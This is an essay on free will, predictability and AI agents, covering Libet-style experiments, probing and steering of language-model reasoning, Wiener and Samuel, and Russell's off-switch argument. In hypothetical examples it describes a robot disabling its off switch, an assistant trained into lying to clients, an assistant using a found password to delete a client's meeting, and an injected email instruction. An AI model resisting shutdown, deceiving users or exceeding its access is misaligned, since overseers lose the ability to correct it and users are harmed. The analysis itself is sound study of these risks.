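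The third assistant makes every announced forecast false, although it could be a deterministic program. However, it can't always falsify a forecast stated as a probability. Suppose the assistant samples its reply and accepts with probability 0.9 − 0.5p, where p is the announced probability that it will accept. At p = 0.6 this equals 0.6, so the forecaster can announce 60% and be right. Such a value always exists if the chance of accepting changes continuously with p. With greedy decoding, the reply can jump from "accept" to "decline" at some value of p, and then there may be no forecast that stays true once announced.

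The same trick works if the agent calculates the forecast itself. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) uses it to argue that no general forecaster is possible:

1. Suppose a program A can take the description of any agent and correctly predict, in finite time, whether the agent will output 0 or 1.
2. Write a program R that runs A on R's own description and then outputs the other digit.
3. If A predicts 0, R outputs 1. If A predicts 1, R outputs 0.
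4. So A is wrong about R, and a forecaster that is always right can't exist.

The paper uses "free will" to mean the ability to act in a way that is unpredictable but not random. This seems too generous, since R is a few lines of code that consult A and swap the digit. The argument also doesn't show that anything is unpredictable to everyone. If A gives R a wrong answer in finite time, a second forecaster can predict R correctly by running it, but that forecaster will be wrong about some other program built to consult it in the same way.

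An outsider can therefore avoid the problem by keeping the forecast secret from an agent that can't calculate it. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács (2024) uses this paradox of predictability against "scientific determinism", a scenario in which free will could not exist. The paradox is a good objection to the claim that someone could always predict everything, including the behaviour of people who hear the prediction, but not to determinism itself. Determinism doesn't require that anyone can predict anything, and R could run in a deterministic world.

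### How long it takes to predict a decider

In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd asks how hard it is to predict a decision. He models a decider as a program that receives a question and either answers yes or no or runs forever. Turing proved that no general method can determine which programs will eventually stop, so no general method can determine whether an arbitrary decider will reach a decision, or what it will be.

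Real deciders can't think forever, so Lloyd also gives them a time limit, T, counted in computing steps and allowed to grow with the length of the input. Silence at the limit counts as "no". Everyone's decision is now predictable in principle, since a forecaster can run the decider until time is up. Lloyd's proof shows that no general method always finishes within the limit. Number all the deciders, and ask each one every numbered question:

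| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Decider 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Decider 3 | no | no | **no** |

Suppose a method could fill in any entry of the endless table within the limit. Someone could then build a decider, G, that looks up the entry in bold for each question and gives the opposite answer, so its answers begin "no, no, yes". G would also finish within the limit, so it would have its own row. But G differs from decider 1 on question 1, from decider 2 on question 2, and so on, so no row can be G's. The method is therefore impossible. According to Lloyd, a method can compute G's answers in on the order of T² steps, or roughly a million for a limit of 1,000.

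Lloyd applies the result to a decider that asks itself what it will decide, and concludes that it "is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself." This would explain why even a deterministic agent feels that its decision is open until it has made it. Minsky and McCarthy traced that feeling to an agent's model of itself, and Lloyd adds a reason why the model can't always predict a decision before the agent makes it.

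The proof shows that any general method must *sometimes* take longer than the decider. Lloyd goes beyond this when he writes that predicting a decision takes, on average, at least as much effort as making it. But a colleague who has noticed that the email assistant always keeps Thursdays free can predict its next refusal in a second, however long its chain of thought. Lloyd gives a similar example. He used to study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the same half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife had known he would.

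The limit also applies to the number of steps rather than the time they take, so a copy of the assistant running the same steps on a faster machine will finish first. Lloyd admits that a neuroscientist might know a woman's decision before she does, but says it would still be open to *her*. This supports epistemic openness, but it doesn't help anyone who thinks she couldn't have free will if the neuroscientist knew her decision first.

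*Free agency and determinism* (2021) discusses Lloyd's argument and looks for an account that depends less on speed. It considers whether an agent could count as the source of its behaviour because predicting that behaviour successfully would typically require an almost exact representation of the relevant features of the process that produces it. Lloyd's wife could predict his lunch without such a representation, so his usual order seems to be poor evidence of free agency on this approach. That is hard to accept if he ordered it because he liked it.

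Lloyd's "Turing test" consists of four questions that agents put to themselves:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I make my decisions by a process that a computer could simulate in principle?
3. Can I model and simulate, at least partially, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

An agent that truthfully answers yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth is likely to *believe* that it has free will. A thermostat fails because it is too simple to simulate itself. Lloyd thinks a smartphone's operating system could pass, since it has to allocate memory and processing time to itself as well as to apps. He says passing doesn't require consciousness, and points out that a trivial program could print "yes, yes, yes, no". A language model could produce the same answers because it had read about the test, so its answers to the last two questions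 need checking against its behaviour.

### Whether language models can predict themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *Looking Inward*. They gave language models hypothetical prompts and asked each model to predict a property of its answer, such as its second character, whether it would be an even number, or whether it would favour the more wealth-seeking option. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave each model the actual prompt in a separate conversation and compared its answer with its prediction.

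Before this training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as if they had always guessed the most common answer. The models then trained on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour, and researchers tested them on kinds of prompts that weren't in the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

A model might learn this from the examples alone, as any observer could. So the researchers also trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour:

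- Llama 70B, a model from Meta, predicted its own answers with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%.
- GPT-4o predicted its own answers with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%.
- More examples didn't close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.
- The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

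In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it anything about its new habits. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%.

Binder and colleagues call this introspection, and suggest that the model works out its answer internally and then reports a property of it. If that's right, the model is making its choice early more than foreseeing it. This would also explain why the models failed at properties of long answers, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. A model produces a long answer over many forward passes and can't do all of that computation in one. This fits Lloyd's point that agents predict their decisions by going through them.

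The models also learned how likely their answers were. For one task, the average error in Llama's probabilities for its own answers fell from 23.0 to 8.7, where zero is perfect, although its training had shown it only its most likely answers. A model can evidently assign probabilities to its own behaviour. But the researchers asked about hypothetical cases, so Levi and Spohn could still deny that it can do so for a choice it is currently making. The forecasts were also secret, since the model didn't see them when it answered the actual prompt.

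The advantage disappeared on a question closer to ordinary self-knowledge, which was whether Llama would abandon its answer when asked "Are you sure?", as language models often do. Llama predicted this with 74.5% accuracy and GPT-4o with 76.5%.

In 2025, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested 21 openly available models on grammar and word prediction, where researchers can read a model's preferences directly from the probabilities it gives to sentences. They found no evidence that a model's answers to direct questions matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a very similar model. This fits with the study by Binder and colleagues, which also found little self-knowledge before training. Together the studies suggest that models can learn to report on their own short answers, but don't reliably do so without training. Whether a model can say *why* it chose something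 is a separate question, since it may write its reasons after the decision.

### Whether free will requires unpredictability

Some writers on AI connect free will with unpredictability more directly. In *Creating Free Will in Artificial Intelligence* (2013), Krausová and Hazan ask whether an AI that fully matches the human mind would need artificial free will, and List cites them as relating free will to unpredictability. *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities* (2018) explicitly states that an agent has free will if, after making a predictable choice, it can immediately make another at random. The email assistant would qualify if it settled on "decline" by greedy decoding and a random module could then change the reply to "accept". But Dennett objected to introducing chance at this point, after the judgment is complete.

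List also cites a 2025 article by the physicist Mark Hadley, but Hadley's earlier work fits the claim poorly. In *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, he writes that unpredictability is "no test of free will". He imagines a fairground automaton that pours a cup of tea and either drinks it or doesn't. With ten cogs of different gear ratios, it would have ten billion internal states, and no spectator could predict what it would do next. A Geiger counter is also unpredictable, and nobody thinks it has free will.

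Hadley proposes challenging the agent to do something it would otherwise almost never do. Someone who always signs with their right hand can sign with the left when asked whether they had to use the right. He models this with a deterministic agent that has an extra goal, "independence", which it satisfies by responding to such challenges. When somebody asks whether it had to take the second biscuit, leaving the biscuit becomes more attractive. If the agent can also challenge itself and keep a record of the results, it will report that it could have done otherwise.

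This agent resembles the assistant that does the opposite of its forecast, except that its goal explains why it does so. Anyone who knows the goal and hears the challenge can still predict what it will do. Hadley's test doesn't distinguish independence from suggestibility. A model that drops a correct answer whenever someone asks "Are you sure?" responds to challenges very reliably, but it is hard to see this as a sign of freedom. The test would be more convincing if the agent sometimes refused a challenge for a good reason, for example when a stranger dares it to prove its freedom by publishing a client's address.

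List replies to the unpredictability claim that people are often predictable because others understand their reasons, as in his example of never ordering alcohol. This seems right. Raising the temperature makes the email assistant harder to predict, but it also weakens the influence of its goal of protecting Thursdays. If greater unpredictability meant greater freedom, the assistant would become freer as its goals had less influence on what it did.

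The alcohol example also separates free choice from deliberation. List presumably knows as well as his friends do that he won't order wine, so by Pereboom's openness condition he can't rationally deliberate about whether to order it. By List's own conditions, he can still freely choose not to order it. If he is still deliberating between juice and mineral water, he needs to be uncertain which he will order, but his friends don't.

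## Decisions that come before the reasoning, in brains and language models

Neuroscientists have tried to predict people's choices from brain activity, sometimes before those people thought they had decided. If the brain settles a choice before the person has thought about it, the thinking may make no difference. Researchers now run similar experiments on language models, whose thinking is partly written text that they can cut short, rewrite or delete.

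### Libet's clock

The best-known experiment is by the American neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet. Scientists already knew that the voltage on the scalp slowly becomes more negative, for up to a second or more, before people move at a time of their own choosing. They called this change the readiness potential. Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, compared its start with the moment when people felt that they wanted to move:

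1. A participant watched a spot of light circle a clock face once every 2.56 seconds.
2. After at least one full circle, the participant flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it.
3. Electrodes recorded the voltage on the scalp and the activity of the arm muscle.
4. The participant then reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move.
5. After 40 movements, the researchers lined up the recordings at the moment of movement and averaged them.

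In other sessions, participants reported the time of a faint pulse on the hand. Libet used their errors to correct the reports by about 50 milliseconds (ms). Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues (2023), in *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?*, give his average times for movements that nobody had planned in advance:

| Event | Time before the movement |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins | 550 ms |
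| Reported awareness of wanting to move | 200 ms |
| The same, after the correction | 150 ms |

Libet concluded that the brain begins a voluntary act unconsciously. As *Volition and the Brain* explains, he argued that causes must come before effects, so the conscious wish can't have started the process that led to the movement. He thought consciousness might still veto the movement before it happened.

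The study had only five participants with usable results, but later experiments have generally confirmed the order of events. The reported times are less reliable. In the replications that Triggiani and colleagues review, the average reported time of wanting to move ranges from 74 to 355 ms before the movement, and it shifts slightly when researchers ask about an "urge" instead of an "intention". In one experiment, people counted backwards in threes from 3,521 while researchers watched for small hand movements. A weaker readiness potential came before movements that the participants hadn't noticed making, so the readiness potential may not be a sign of a decision.

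Another objection is that the participants had consciously decided to move when they agreed to take part. According to *The performance of mind*, only their awareness of the exact timing came late.

In 2008 Chun Siong Soon and colleagues tried to predict which action people would choose, and when. Participants in a brain scanner pressed a left or right button whenever they liked, and timed their decision by remembering which letter was on a screen when they made it (*Consciousness, decision making, and volition*). A program trained on the scans predicted the button with 55–60% accuracy up to 7 seconds before the reported decision, according to *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*. The earliest information came from the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain. Bode, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation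 of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (2011).

The program predicted correctly 55% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence of an early leaning towards one button, but if the brain had already made the choice 7 seconds earlier, we would expect a good measurement to predict it much better. The scanner may have missed most of the relevant activity.

### Noise that crosses a threshold

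In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed a different explanation of the readiness potential. In their model, a quantity x, which represents activity in the brain's movement areas, changes a little at each moment:

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + (I − k·x(t))·Δt + c·ξ·√Δt

Here I is a weak, constant push towards moving, which comes from having agreed to move at some point. The term k·x is a leak that pulls x back down. The last term is noise, where ξ is a new random number at each step and c sets the size of the noise. The person moves when x crosses a threshold.

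If I = 0.1, k = 0.5 and the threshold is 0.3, then without noise x would settle at I/k = 0.2 and the person would never move. Noise makes x wander around 0.2 until a chance run of upward steps takes it past 0.3. Because x changes gradually, it has usually been climbing for a while before it crosses. The researchers line up their recordings at the movement and look backwards, so their average includes only climbs that reached the threshold and leaves out those that fell back. The average therefore shows a smooth rise, even though no decision had been made when the rise began. Share prices lined up on the day each share reached a record high would also show a rise beforehand.

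In this model, the decision is the crossing of the threshold, which *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* puts at about 150 ms before the movement. People report wanting to move at close to the same time, so Libet's gap between making a decision and being aware of it nearly disappears.

The model also implies that the readiness potential should be absent when reasons drive the choice. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues tested this in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019). Eighteen people chose between pairs of charities by pressing a key. In some rounds, the choice determined which charity would get $1,000. In others, each charity got $500 whichever key the participant pressed.

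| | Choice matters | Choice doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to respond | 2.33 s | 0.99 s |
| Agreement with the participant's earlier ratings of the charities | 91% | 52% |
| Participants whose scalp voltage clearly fell in the last second | 5 of 18 | 14 of 18 |

On average, the researchers found a clear readiness potential for the choices that didn't matter and none for the choices that did. The evidence that it was completely absent was only moderate and depended on which stretch of the recording they used as a baseline. But the difference between the two kinds of choice was large, and it remained when they compared the quickest participants in one condition with the slowest in the other.

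Other evidence suggests that noise isn't the full explanation. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, let people skip a dull waiting task whenever they liked, or told them when to skip. Brain recordings became more alike from trial to trial before the skips that people chose, which suggests a consistent preparation process. The noise model can reproduce this only if the noise also shrinks before the movement. *Slow Accumulations of Neural Activities in Multiple Cortical Regions Precede Self-Initiation* reports a slow build-up in several parts of the brain seconds before people moved, though aligning the scans to the moment of movement may select for rises in activity in the same way.

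Whichever account is right, Libet's result doesn't generalise easily to the choices that matter most for free will. Noise that determines when someone flexes a wrist is about as harmless as the noise that determined which of Dennett's soup cans someone picked. The experiment with charities shows only that the readiness potential isn't a general sign of an unconscious decision, not that conscious thought controls serious choices.

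### Reading a model's answer before it reasons

Researchers can look for an early decision in a language model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They train a probe, a small program that predicts the model's eventual answer from these numbers, and test it on new questions. If the probe succeeds using activations from before the model has written any reasoning, those activations already contained information about the answer.

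*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) did this with five small models from Google and Alibaba on four kinds of question with two possible answers. It scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Type of question | Probe score before the reasoning | Average gain in accuracy from writing the reasoning |
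|---|---|---|
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 0.99–1.00 | 1.2 points |
| Is this behaviour socially acceptable? | 0.99–1.00 | −0.2 points |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 0.81–0.96 | 9.4 points |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 0.69–0.88 | 9.7 points |

The probes were nearly perfect on tasks where reasoning hardly helped, and weaker on tasks where it helped more. This makes sense, because a model that can answer in one step doesn't need to work out the answer in writing.

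Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a model calls a tool or answers without one, which is closer to an agent's choices. They tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. Before the first word of reasoning, their probes for this decision scored above 0.95 in three of the four combinations and above 0.90 in the fourth. The score fell early in the reasoning and then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The probes' predictions at the start and end matched more than 80% of the time.

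In a minority of cases, the indicated choice changed along the way. High probe scores may also be easier to get than they look. If a user asks for the weather and the only tool sets the volume, we can predict without looking inside the model that it probably won't call the tool. A probe may partly be detecting that the tool doesn't fit, which is a reason for the choice but not necessarily the choice itself.

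A probe can also pick up the word that the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave models puzzles with several named candidates and probed them just before their reasoning first named a wrong one. In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe identified the candidate about to appear 97% of the time, against 23% for guessing. A probe trained to find the final answer at the same moment was right 22% of the time, against 19% for guessing. The final answer became easy to read only just before the model wrote it. But with a different model, a different kind of probe and general-knowledge questions, the final answer was much easier to read than the next option the model would name, even before the reasoning had mentioned any option. The researchers couldn't determine which of these changes reversed the result.

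### Harder questions

The difficulty of the questions seems to explain part of the disagreement. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They compared two sets of four-choice questions, one mostly testing recall and the other requiring graduate-level science. At each point in the reasoning, they used a probe to predict the model's final answer, made the model answer immediately, and had another language model judge whether the text so far already revealed an answer.

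On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the text revealed anything. By the probe's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was at least 90% confident throughout on 215 of 522 questions, yet it still went through the options in writing. In one case it wrote that it needed to recall a term when the probe already showed the answer. On the science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved as the text grew.

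The model sometimes changed its answer on easy questions too. One question was what a line of Python 3 code would print. The probe favoured the answer that is right for Python 2 until, late in the reasoning, the model wrote that the two versions differ. Its written answer and the probe's reading then changed together. Such reconsiderations and sudden realisations were about twice as common in responses where the probe didn't show high confidence throughout.

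Smaller models depend more on writing out their reasoning. The smallest version of DeepSeek-R1 started near chance on the same recall questions that the largest could answer almost immediately. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studied models that may act or abstain, also found that the decision formed late in the reasoning. A language model can therefore decide early on one question and late on another, and the evidence does not support a general claim that models reason only after deciding.

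### Pushing the answer and watching the reasoning

A probe shows only a correlation, so Cox and colleagues also steered the model's activations to push it towards the opposite answer, much as in the machine version of Pereboom's button. When the question was whether the footballer Lionel Messi could plausibly have shot a free throw, a basketball shot, the steered model wrote that Messi is a basketball player and answered "yes". In other cases the model gave correct facts and then an answer that didn't follow from them. Pushes of the same size in random directions changed fewer answers.

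Steering continued while the model wrote its answer, so in some cases it may have changed the final word directly instead of an earlier decision. It also had little effect on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model.

Esakkiraja and colleagues got larger effects on the choice of tool. Their strongest steering flipped between 11% and 79% of 100 choices, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. Steering with an unrelated pattern flipped none. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", the unsteered model correctly explained that it couldn't play music, but the steered model reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. When steering made Qwen3-4B call tools it had not called before, two other language models usually judged that it had invented facts or user wishes to support the call.

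People also make up reasons for their choices, even when no one has steered them. A sensible written explanation of why the email assistant declined a meeting is therefore weak evidence of what led it to decline.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Changing the reasoning text is a more direct test of whether it affects the answer. Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with dots. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. The largest share was 52%, for the larger Google model on the sports questions.

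The researchers then replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. On the anachronism questions, this changed more than half of every model's answers, even though the models could answer these questions without reasoning.

*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) tested which features of the text matter, using eight model configurations and three question sets. Shuffling the sentences barely changed accuracy, while shuffling the words lowered it considerably. Keeping words together in groups of three recovered much of the loss. The answers evidently depended on the written reasoning but not much on its order, which is odd if a model follows it as an argument. However, a shuffled text still contains every intermediate result, and a person could probably also use a colleague's notes in the wrong order.

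Han and colleagues ran an exploratory test in the other direction. They replaced the activations just before the model named one candidate with those from just before it named another. This changed the next name in the text in 70% of cases, but the final answer in only 0.5%. The model could evidently name a candidate in its text without committing to it as its final answer.

### What would count against a compatibilist reading

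An early leaning isn't yet a decision if later reasons can still change it. Suppose a probe shows, before an email assistant has written anything, that it will probably decline a Thursday meeting. The assistant then checks the calendar, finds that the meeting will take ten minutes, and accepts. Similarly, a juror's first impression may predict the verdict fairly well, but the evidence can still change the juror's mind.

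A decision that comes before the reasoning may still be the agent's own. The model processes the instruction to protect Thursdays before it writes a word. If the assistant leans towards refusing only when it has that instruction, its goal has causal control of the choice in List's sense, even if it never writes out an argument. The same is true of the driver who brakes automatically, since he still acts on something he cares about.

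But if an assistant's written reasoning never changes what it does, that reasoning doesn't control its actions. Asking such an assistant to think carefully before replying to a client would delay the reply without changing it.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by changing the assistant's goals and then, independently, the reasons that come up while it writes:

| Early leaning changes with the goals | New reasons in the text change the action | What this suggests |
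|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Its goals control the action, and so does its written reasoning |
| Yes | No | Its goals control the action, but it can't respond to anything it learns while writing |
| No | Yes | Its written reasoning can correct a bias |
| No | No | Neither its goals nor its reasoning controls the action |

The last result would count against a compatibilist reading. Such an assistant would refuse just as often without the instruction about Thursdays, and would keep refusing after learning, halfway through its reasoning, that the sender had an emergency. If its refusals depended on the sender's typeface, it would be hard to say it had freely chosen to refuse, however good its explanations were.

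Predicting the choice early, even perfectly, wouldn't count against it in this way, any more than List's predictable restaurant order does.

The published experiments on language models mostly vary the question or the activations and leave the model's goals alone, so they don't fill in the first column. The tool experiments come closest. Without steering, the models often didn't use a tool that didn't fit the request, so their early leaning seems to have followed a relevant reason. Similarly, people's $1,000 choices in the charity experiment matched their earlier ratings 91% of the time, as a compatibilist would expect if their preferences controlled what they did.

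## Whether an AI needs free will to have goals or be dangerous

Many people would be reassured if the email assistant had no free will on any theory. They say that an AI "just follows its programming", and conclude that it can't have goals of its own or act against the people who made it. Whether that follows depends on what "programming" means.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's replies

In the 1840s the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

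In 1950, Turing answered Ada Lovelace's claim that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything. Following the physicist Douglas Hartree, he pointed out that she was describing the machines she knew and hadn't ruled out one that learns. He also noted that the Analytical Engine, with enough storage and speed, could have imitated any other digital computer, so if any of them can originate something, it could have too.

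Turing's better-known reply is to the claim that a machine can never surprise us. He said machines surprised him very often, usually because he had calculated hastily. He expected critics to say that the surprise came from his own mind, and answered that this is just as true when a person or a book surprises someone. He blamed the claim on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict its output for untried numbers from the outputs they had seen.

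Surprise is weak evidence that a machine has goals, since a falling roof tile can surprise people too. But Turing's reply shows that someone can give a machine orders without knowing what it will do.

*No Ghost in the Machine*, published later in The American Scholar, defends Lovelace by arguing that the computer "preserves our thoughts in executable form". This describes payroll software well but fits a language model poorly, because nobody ever had the thoughts that its billions of weights would have to preserve.

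### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the idea that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main example was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

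In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Arthur Samuel of IBM explains that he gave his program the rules, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete list of features that might matter in a position. He didn't know how much weight each feature should have, so the program had to learn the weights by playing.

Wiener worried about machines that carry out their orders too literally and too fast. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learns he should have stopped. A machine that learned to fight by playing war games might win on points while destroying the country it was defending, if the rules for winning left out what the country's people cared about. Wiener thought people should be sure that a machine's purpose is "the purpose which we really desire".

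Samuel replied in *Science* a few months later. According to extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. He said that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

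Samuel's point about the will doesn't answer the bottle factory example. The factory has no will and does exactly what its owner ordered. Overproduction is subsidiary to that order in Samuel's sense, but the owner would have forbidden it if he had thought of it. Wiener had made the same point in 1949. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes his prediction that machines will do what we ask and "not what we ought to ask them to do". Samuel (1981) endorsed an earlier statement by Wiener that the danger of machines lies in human "stupidities and shortcomings" and not in "an independent will", but he considered Wiener's later fears largely unjustified.

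Samuel's objection is stronger against another passage, where Wiener compares intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman masters. The slaves had wills and interests of their own, and Wiener doesn't explain where a machine would get them.

Wiener and Samuel also disagreed about whether people would understand the machines they built. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reports Samuel's view that a machine can't do anything intelligent until someone has shown it how, so human understanding has to grow first. Wiener expected that designers would stop understanding how their machines reached conclusions, and might work it out only long after the machine had finished. Language models fit Wiener's prediction better, since developers can train a model but can't tell from its weights why it gives a particular answer.

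Compatibilists would reject the choice Samuel offers between magic and an illusory will, because they think a person's actions can be mechanical and still express a real will. Burck also describes the view of the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that genes program people at birth and experience programs them afterwards. If they are right, people just follow their programming too, so the fact that an agent does so can't show that it has no goals.

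### Four meanings of "programming"

Turing proposed a learning machine with a starting program, rewards and punishments, rules that it acquires, and orders given in a language. An LLM agent has something similar to each, and people call all of them its programming.

| Meaning | Example in the email assistant | What following it rules out | What following it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | Code that stops the loop after 50 steps | A 51st step, unless something malfunctions | Results the programmer didn't foresee |
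| Training objective | A score that rewarded polite, accurate replies | Very little, because nobody scores the finished model as it works | Any habit that scored well in training |
| Learned weights | The numbers that determine each token's score | Any behaviour that the weights don't produce | Goals that the developers would reject |
| Instructions in the prompt | "Keep Thursdays free" | Accepting a Thursday meeting | Harmful ways of keeping Thursdays free |

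Hand-written rules are the closest to what Lovelace had in mind, and they constrain the assistant. If the code gives it no way to send money, it can't send any through its tools. But code that lets it browse the web and run programs permits far more actions than anyone has considered.

A model's goal can differ from its training objective, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose raters reward replies that leave clients satisfied. If the raters can't check the facts, an honest refusal and one that invents a family emergency may both score well. Training then strengthens both habits, so the assistant may lie to clients even though no one wanted it to.

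A model always follows its weights, just as a person always follows her neurons, but this doesn't settle what either is trying to do. Turing thought readers might find it paradoxical for a machine to change its own rules. He answered that the basic learning rules stay the same while the rules the machine learns can change, and he compared this to the US Constitution. He added that the teacher will often be largely ignorant of what happens inside the machine.

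In Turing's design, a machine that accepted the order "Do your homework now" as well established would start its homework automatically. A prompt doesn't guarantee that an AI assistant will obey it. An instruction to keep Thursdays free makes the assistant more likely to refuse requests for that day, but a sentence in a stranger's email telling it to ignore its user might also affect how it responds.

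The objection that an AI only follows its programming, and so can't act against its makers, uses "programming" to mean both the AI's weights and its makers' intentions. An AI does follow its weights, but this would stop it from acting against its makers only if the weights always matched their intentions.

### A robot that can't fetch coffee when it's off

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, the co-author of the AI textbook that List quotes, argues that a machine could resist being switched off without any desire to live. His example is a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. The reasoning runs roughly:

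1. The robot picks whichever action gives it the best chance of fetching the coffee.
2. It can predict that it won't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off.
3. It has some way to make this less likely, such as disabling its switch.
4. So it will disable the switch, unless doing so costs too much.

Suppose the robot succeeds with probability *s* if nobody interferes. Suppose also that someone will switch it off with probability *p*, and that disabling the switch takes time that lowers its chance of success by *c*. The robot succeeds with probability *s*(1 − *p*) if it leaves the switch alone and *s* − *c* if it disables it, so it disables the switch when *ps* is greater than *c*. With *s* = 0.95, *p* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.02, disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 0.855 to 0.93. If *p* is only 0.01, disabling the switch would lower that chance from about 0.94 to 0.93, so the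 robot leaves the switch alone.

None of these steps mentions free will or consciousness. They do assume that the robot has a stable objective, cares about nothing else and predicts consequences.

One reply is that the robot's "goal" is only our description of a mechanism. List and Dennett would disagree about how much this matters, but the robot's calculation is the same if we drop the word and say that the program selects whichever action its model rates as most likely to end with coffee in the cup. The risk to someone standing between the robot and the coffee machine is also the same.

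The reply works better against careless uses of the argument. Describing an agent by its goals helps to predict its behaviour in new situations only if those goals are stable. If the email assistant protects Thursdays under one wording of the prompt but not another, we can't infer that it would resist shutdown to protect them. Russell's conclusion applies to current LLM agents only as far as they consistently pursue an objective, and testers have to measure that.

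Another reply is that people can correct a machine without a will as they would any other tool. This is largely right, since developers can retrain the assistant, take away its access or restore an earlier version, and it won't resist out of pride. But these remedies, like an off switch, are little use unless somebody notices the problem in time. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but he can't stand because his body doesn't tell him what position he is in.

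The machine also has to leave the switch working. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues, analyses when a machine would have a reason to do this. Suppose the assistant is considering cancelling a meeting. It estimates a 70% chance that cancelling is worth 10 to its user and a 30% chance that it does 20 worth of damage.

- Cancelling immediately is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average.
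- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Letting the user decide is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, if the user stops only the harmful cancellation.

An assistant that wants what its user wants does best by deferring to the user. Deferring has no advantage if the assistant is certain that cancelling is good, and it has less advantage if the user often makes mistakes. So whether people can correct a machine depends on its objective and how confident it is, not on whether it has a will.

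Even an agent that would never interfere with its off switch can do harm before anyone notices. Suppose the email assistant, told to keep Thursdays free, comes across the password to a client's calendar and deletes a meeting there. If its user finds out a week later, switching the assistant off won't undo the damage. Nobody authorised the assistant to use the password, but we can explain why it did so from its instruction and its access, without a theory of free will.

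### Moral agents without free will

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that an AI without free will can be a moral agent, and so can do wrong as well as cause harm. On their account, a system is a moral agent if it interacts with its environment, can change its state without an outside stimulus, can change the rules by which it behaves, and can cause moral good or evil. List quotes their conclusion that there is room for moral agents "not necessarily exhibiting free will or mental states".

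Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for a harm if it was the source, and people can then repair, disconnect or delete the agent. They think responsibility, which makes blame and punishment appropriate, requires more.

The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that moral agency requires an intention to act, which comes from an agent's freedom. She thinks computer systems matter morally but get their purposes from their designers and users, so they are never moral agents. List and Keshet also tie responsibility to some kind of free will, though only Keshet concludes that language models don't meet this condition.

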